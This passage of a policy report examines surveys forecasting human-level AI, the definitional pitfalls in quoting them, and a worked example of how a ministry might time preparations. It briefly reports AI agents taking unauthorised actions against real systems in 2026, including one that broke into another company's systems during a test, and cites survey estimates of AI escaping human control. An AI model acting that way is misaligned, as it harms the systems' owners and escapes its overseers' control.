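The definition of HLMI creates a further difficulty because it requires every task. HLMI therefore arrives only when the slowest task is done, while the tasks that surprised everybody were done early. Suppose that human work consisted of 100 tasks, each with a 95% chance of being done by 2035. If the tasks were independent, the chance of all 100 being done would be 0.6%. If one general method solved them all together, it would be 95%. Grading forecasts of single tasks gives little evidence about which case is closer to the truth, although ChatGPT's five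 tasks at once are some evidence for the general method. The tasks done early have mostly been in text, code and mathematics, but HLMI also includes physical work such as wiring a house. In 2023 Levermore judged that robotics had progressed more slowly than the 2016 respondents expected.

Success in mathematics and programming could bring the slow tasks forward if AI then speeds up research on robots and everything else. Someone who expects that should take the 2026 results as strong evidence for an early date, but someone who thinks a lack of data or hardware will keep progress on physical work slow can accept all of those results and still forecast a date in the 2050s.

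A panel's members answer both short-term and long-term questions, so researchers can test whether accuracy on the first is linked to a particular view on the second. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to find the panellists who were most accurate on questions like the coding benchmark and see what else they believe. If they expect AGI well before the rest of the panel does, that would be a better reason to move the date than the panel's average error. The AI Digest survey included a rough version of this comparison and found no difference, but it covered only one year and a group whose members mostly agreed about the date.

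## Using a survey figure in a policy decision

Few ministers will read a survey of AI researchers, and most get one line of it in a briefing. An official has usually taken that line from a review, and the survey's definition of human-level AI can be lost or changed at each step.

### How advisory documents use the surveys

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report series at their 2023 Bletchley Park summit. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on new work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. They think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

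The International AI Safety Report describes the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations. Using a short horizon and several scenarios avoids most of the problems with a single distant date, but an official deciding whether to spend money this year still has to judge how likely each scenario is.

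Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review for RAND, rely more on the conference-author surveys. In the summary, they correctly define HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task. But in the methods chapter, they describe the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey as the gap between full automation of labor and machines that match "a typical human" in most professions. The "typical human" definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll, and nobody who took the 2023 survey saw it.

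The mix-up makes the gap look easy to explain, because machines that match a typical person in most professions should arrive long before machines that beat people in all of them. It also attaches 2047 to an easier milestone than the one respondents were asked about, and they would presumably have given an earlier year for it. An official who relied on that chapter would think researchers didn't expect machines to match typical workers until 2047, and would probably plan too late.

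The appendix has a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues describe a consistent shift toward earlier estimates, but their example dates move later, from midcentury in the 2012–13 poll to 2061 in the 2016 survey, before moving earlier, to 2047 in the 2023 one. They explain that language models drafted most of the text, that some drafts "conflated distinct concepts", and that every author checked every reference. Checking that a reference exists won't catch a definition that belongs to a different survey, whoever made the mistake.

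Their main advice still holds despite these slips because it doesn't depend on a date. They treat the general shift toward earlier forecasts as a robust signal and any specific year as a weak one, and they advise planners to prepare for a range of futures.

A survey published under an official name may not represent an official view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions about the American economy to economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results as a working paper, with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so a briefing that called them "the Fed's forecast" would be wrong.

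### Who "the experts" are

In 2026 two American think tanks published surveys of "experts" that a reader could easily confuse with surveys of AI researchers.

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, describe 362 responses to *AI and the Next Global Order*, a questionnaire that the Council on Foreign Relations sent to its members and partner institutes. Of the 232 people who described their work, 17%, or about 40, were mainly in AI or computer science research. Respondents predicted how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035 and how well countries would coordinate their rules, but they were not asked when human-level AI would arrive.

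The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published survey answers from 111 people, 87% of whom serve or have served in the US government (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Their median best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032.

| Survey | Who the respondents were | How many worked in AI | 50% year or best guess |
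| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference authors, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | All had published AI research | 2047 (every task), 2116 (every occupation) |
| LEAP, 2026 | Researchers, AI industry staff, economists, policy specialists | 152 of 339 at launch were computer scientists or in the AI industry | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| IST, 2026 | US national-security practitioners | Not reported | 2032 |
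| CFR, 2026 | Foreign-policy leaders | 17% of those who gave a profile | Not asked |

LEAP and IST were collecting answers at the same time in the spring of 2026, and their medians are 18 years apart, but they asked about different events. LEAP's year is for a commercial system that meets a cost limit and that most panellists agree is AGI, while IST's respondents only had to imagine such a system emerging. The gap therefore doesn't show that security officials expect AGI 18 years sooner than LEAP's panel does.

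The samples differ too. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that this may have overrepresented people who already see AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported IST's project.

### Six checks before quoting a figure

1. Find the question as respondents saw it. Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 70% called a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". Respondents had actually rated how much an accident would affect governance if one happened within three years. They never judged which event was most likely, and more than 70% expected a binding treaty to have the same effect.

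2. Find out who answered that question. In the foreword to IST's survey, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The figure is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or 34 people out of 111. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both, so some of them may have thought the risk was just under their limit.

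3. Look at the spread before the middle. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one of the survey's authors saying that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. In the CFR survey, 46% expected a few actors to dominate the most advanced AI and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Only one in ten chose a score near the midpoint, so an average would describe very few of them.

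4. Ask for the early tail, and don't mistake a share of people for a probability. IST's summary gives "63 percent by 2032" for AGI-like systems, which is the share of respondents whose best guess was 2032 or earlier. It isn't a 63% chance. Among the five invented researchers at the start of this report, three had a 50% year of 2050 or earlier, but their average probability for 2050 was only 41%.

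5. Compare only like with like. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their dates are close to other forecasts, and see this as evidence that different groups have recognised the same leap in capability. One of the forecasts they cite is a Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which is an easier milestone than human-level intelligence in all domains.

6. Date the answer by when people gave it. IST closed its survey on 15 July 2026 and published the results in September. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The answers about losing control of AI therefore came before one of the best-known examples of it.

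### A ministry in December 2026

Suppose a ministry is considering three proposals. The first is a team to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The second is an emergency income scheme that could pay large numbers of displaced workers at once and would take five years to legislate and build. The third is a pension reform, phased in over 15 years, that would make pensions less dependent on wage taxes.

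The testing team doesn't need a forecast of human-level AI, so the ministry should start now. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined, and several AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems in the summer of 2026.

For the other two, the ministry needs a rule for choosing between the 10% year and the 50% year. Suppose preparing costs C, and being unprepared when the machines arrive costs L. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival, p, satisfies

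p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If the income scheme costs €1 billion to set up and not having it when human-level AI arrives would cost €10 billion, it is worth having once the chance of arrival reaches 10%. If the pension reform costs €50 billion and not having it would cost €100 billion, the chance has to reach 50%. In general, the relevant survey figure is the 10% year for cheap protection against a large loss and the 50% year for expensive measures that are hard to reverse.

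The ministry applies the six checks to the 2023 conference-author survey. The respondents know the technology but not necessarily labour markets. They disagreed widely, and their forecasts are three years old. Adjusting for the time that has passed without HLMI, as for the earlier waves, moves the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving from 2027 to roughly 2030. The table below applies the same adjustment to the other dates.

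| | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% year in the 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10% year, adjusted to December 2026 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Latest start for the income scheme | 2025 | 2035 |
| 50% year in the 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% year, adjusted to December 2026 | 2049 | 2118 |
| Latest start for the pension reform | 2034 | 2103 |

The adjustment allows only for the passage of time. AI's progress since 2023, especially in mathematics, is a reason to move the dates earlier again. The ministry should use the 2024 wave's dates instead if that wave used the same questions and method.

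The ministry is already a year late in starting the income scheme if it uses the task question, but it can wait nine years if it uses the occupation question. Switching from the task question to the occupation question also moves the start of the pension reform from the next decade to the next century. If an adviser instead treated IST's 2032 as a 50% year, the ministry should have started the pension reform in 2017.

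I would not expect any ministry to resolve that disagreement by choosing the survey question it prefers. The income scheme is the easier decision, because starting it now costs little if the later dates are right, and a great deal is at stake if the earlier dates are right. The pension reform should wait for a review in a few years, since the evidence for 2034 is no better than the evidence for 2103.

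Neither question gives the date when employers would replace workers. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the year a capability first exists from the year people deploy it widely and the year it changes the economy. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories took two to four decades to appear, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The ministry could build the income scheme now and start payments only when it sees jobs disappearing, as long as the law and payment system are already in place.

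A better arrival date also would not tell the ministry how large the scheme should be. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about AI's long-run economic effects mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected it at different times. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the experts expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. That forecast would help the ministry decide the scheme's size.

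### How much weight the surveys deserve

Some people would leave the surveys out of the decision. Researchers' shorter-range forecasts have a mixed record, nobody has a record of predicting AGI, and a change of wording moves the forecast date by 69 years. Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues list money diverted from present problems, rules that favour large companies over start-ups, and research that those rules prevent. They also warn that the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early can, taken to extremes, justify almost any spending on precautions. Some of IST's respondents rejected AGI as a basis for policy, and one argued that national-security agencies could improve their capabilities without judging how likely AGI was.

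Others think wide disagreement among informed people is a reason to prepare. If researchers can't agree whether human-level AI is ten years away or a hundred, nobody can treat the next ten years as safe. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. Anyone who discards the surveys also has to get a probability from somewhere else. The prediction markets and computing-power models that Sarma and colleagues reviewed put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than the surveys do.

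The two sides disagree more about the surveys than about what to do. Distrusting a survey widens the range of possible dates in both directions, making it harder to rule out either 2030 or 2100. Suppose the ministry trusts two advisers equally, and one gives a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2035 while the other gives a 0% chance. The average is 20%, which is enough to justify the income scheme but not the pension reform.

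The sceptics are therefore right that 2047 is a poor target date for expensive plans. To reject the cheap ones, they would have to show that the chance of early arrival is very small. They can't show that from the forecasters' poor track record, especially when most of the recent errors were about things that happened sooner than forecast. Their objection is stronger for preparations that go out of date. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, so tests written in 2026 will be worthless if human-level AI arrives in 2050. Trained staff and the legal power to inspect AI systems should last longer.

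### What to read alongside a survey

A ministry should also look at what AI systems can do. METR, for instance, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, and Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They suggest that planners revisit their assumptions if AI can independently finish software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They would use these thresholds to prompt a review, not to trigger a policy automatically, because AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones without much change in policy.

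These measures also have limits. AI companies hold the best data on how much of their research is done by AI, and they have reasons not to share it. Their enormous spending suggests that they expect rapid progress, but they may also be spending because they fear falling behind a rival.

Measurements matter partly because people misjudge their own experience. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason to be careful with any survey that asks people to estimate how much AI helps them.

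### Better surveys for policymakers

The simplest improvement would be to put the same question to different groups. IST's survey has four authors, two of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which was asking LEAP's panel about AGI in the same weeks. If IST had included LEAP's question, the 18-year difference between the two medians would have given policymakers some evidence of how the groups differ. Karger and colleagues did this with their five groups and found more disagreement within each group than between groups.

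Surveys could also ask what would change a forecast. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show what difference a decision would make. A survey could ask researchers for the year by which they see a 10% chance of human-level AI, first under current policy and then under, say, a limit on the computing power used to train AI.

Survey organizers could publish faster. If human-level AI could arrive within a few years, a survey that takes more than a year to appear is of little use to a ministry with a five-year project. Asking the same short list of questions every few months would be more useful than running a long questionnaire every other year. Each release could give the years by which respondents see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI.

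Pollsters have rarely asked how much warning to expect before human-level AI, which may matter more to a ministry than the predicted arrival date. IST asked whether reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system, and 39% of respondents were confident that they would, while 39% were sceptical. A follow-up question about how many months of warning they expected would help a ministry decide which preparations it could safely postpone.
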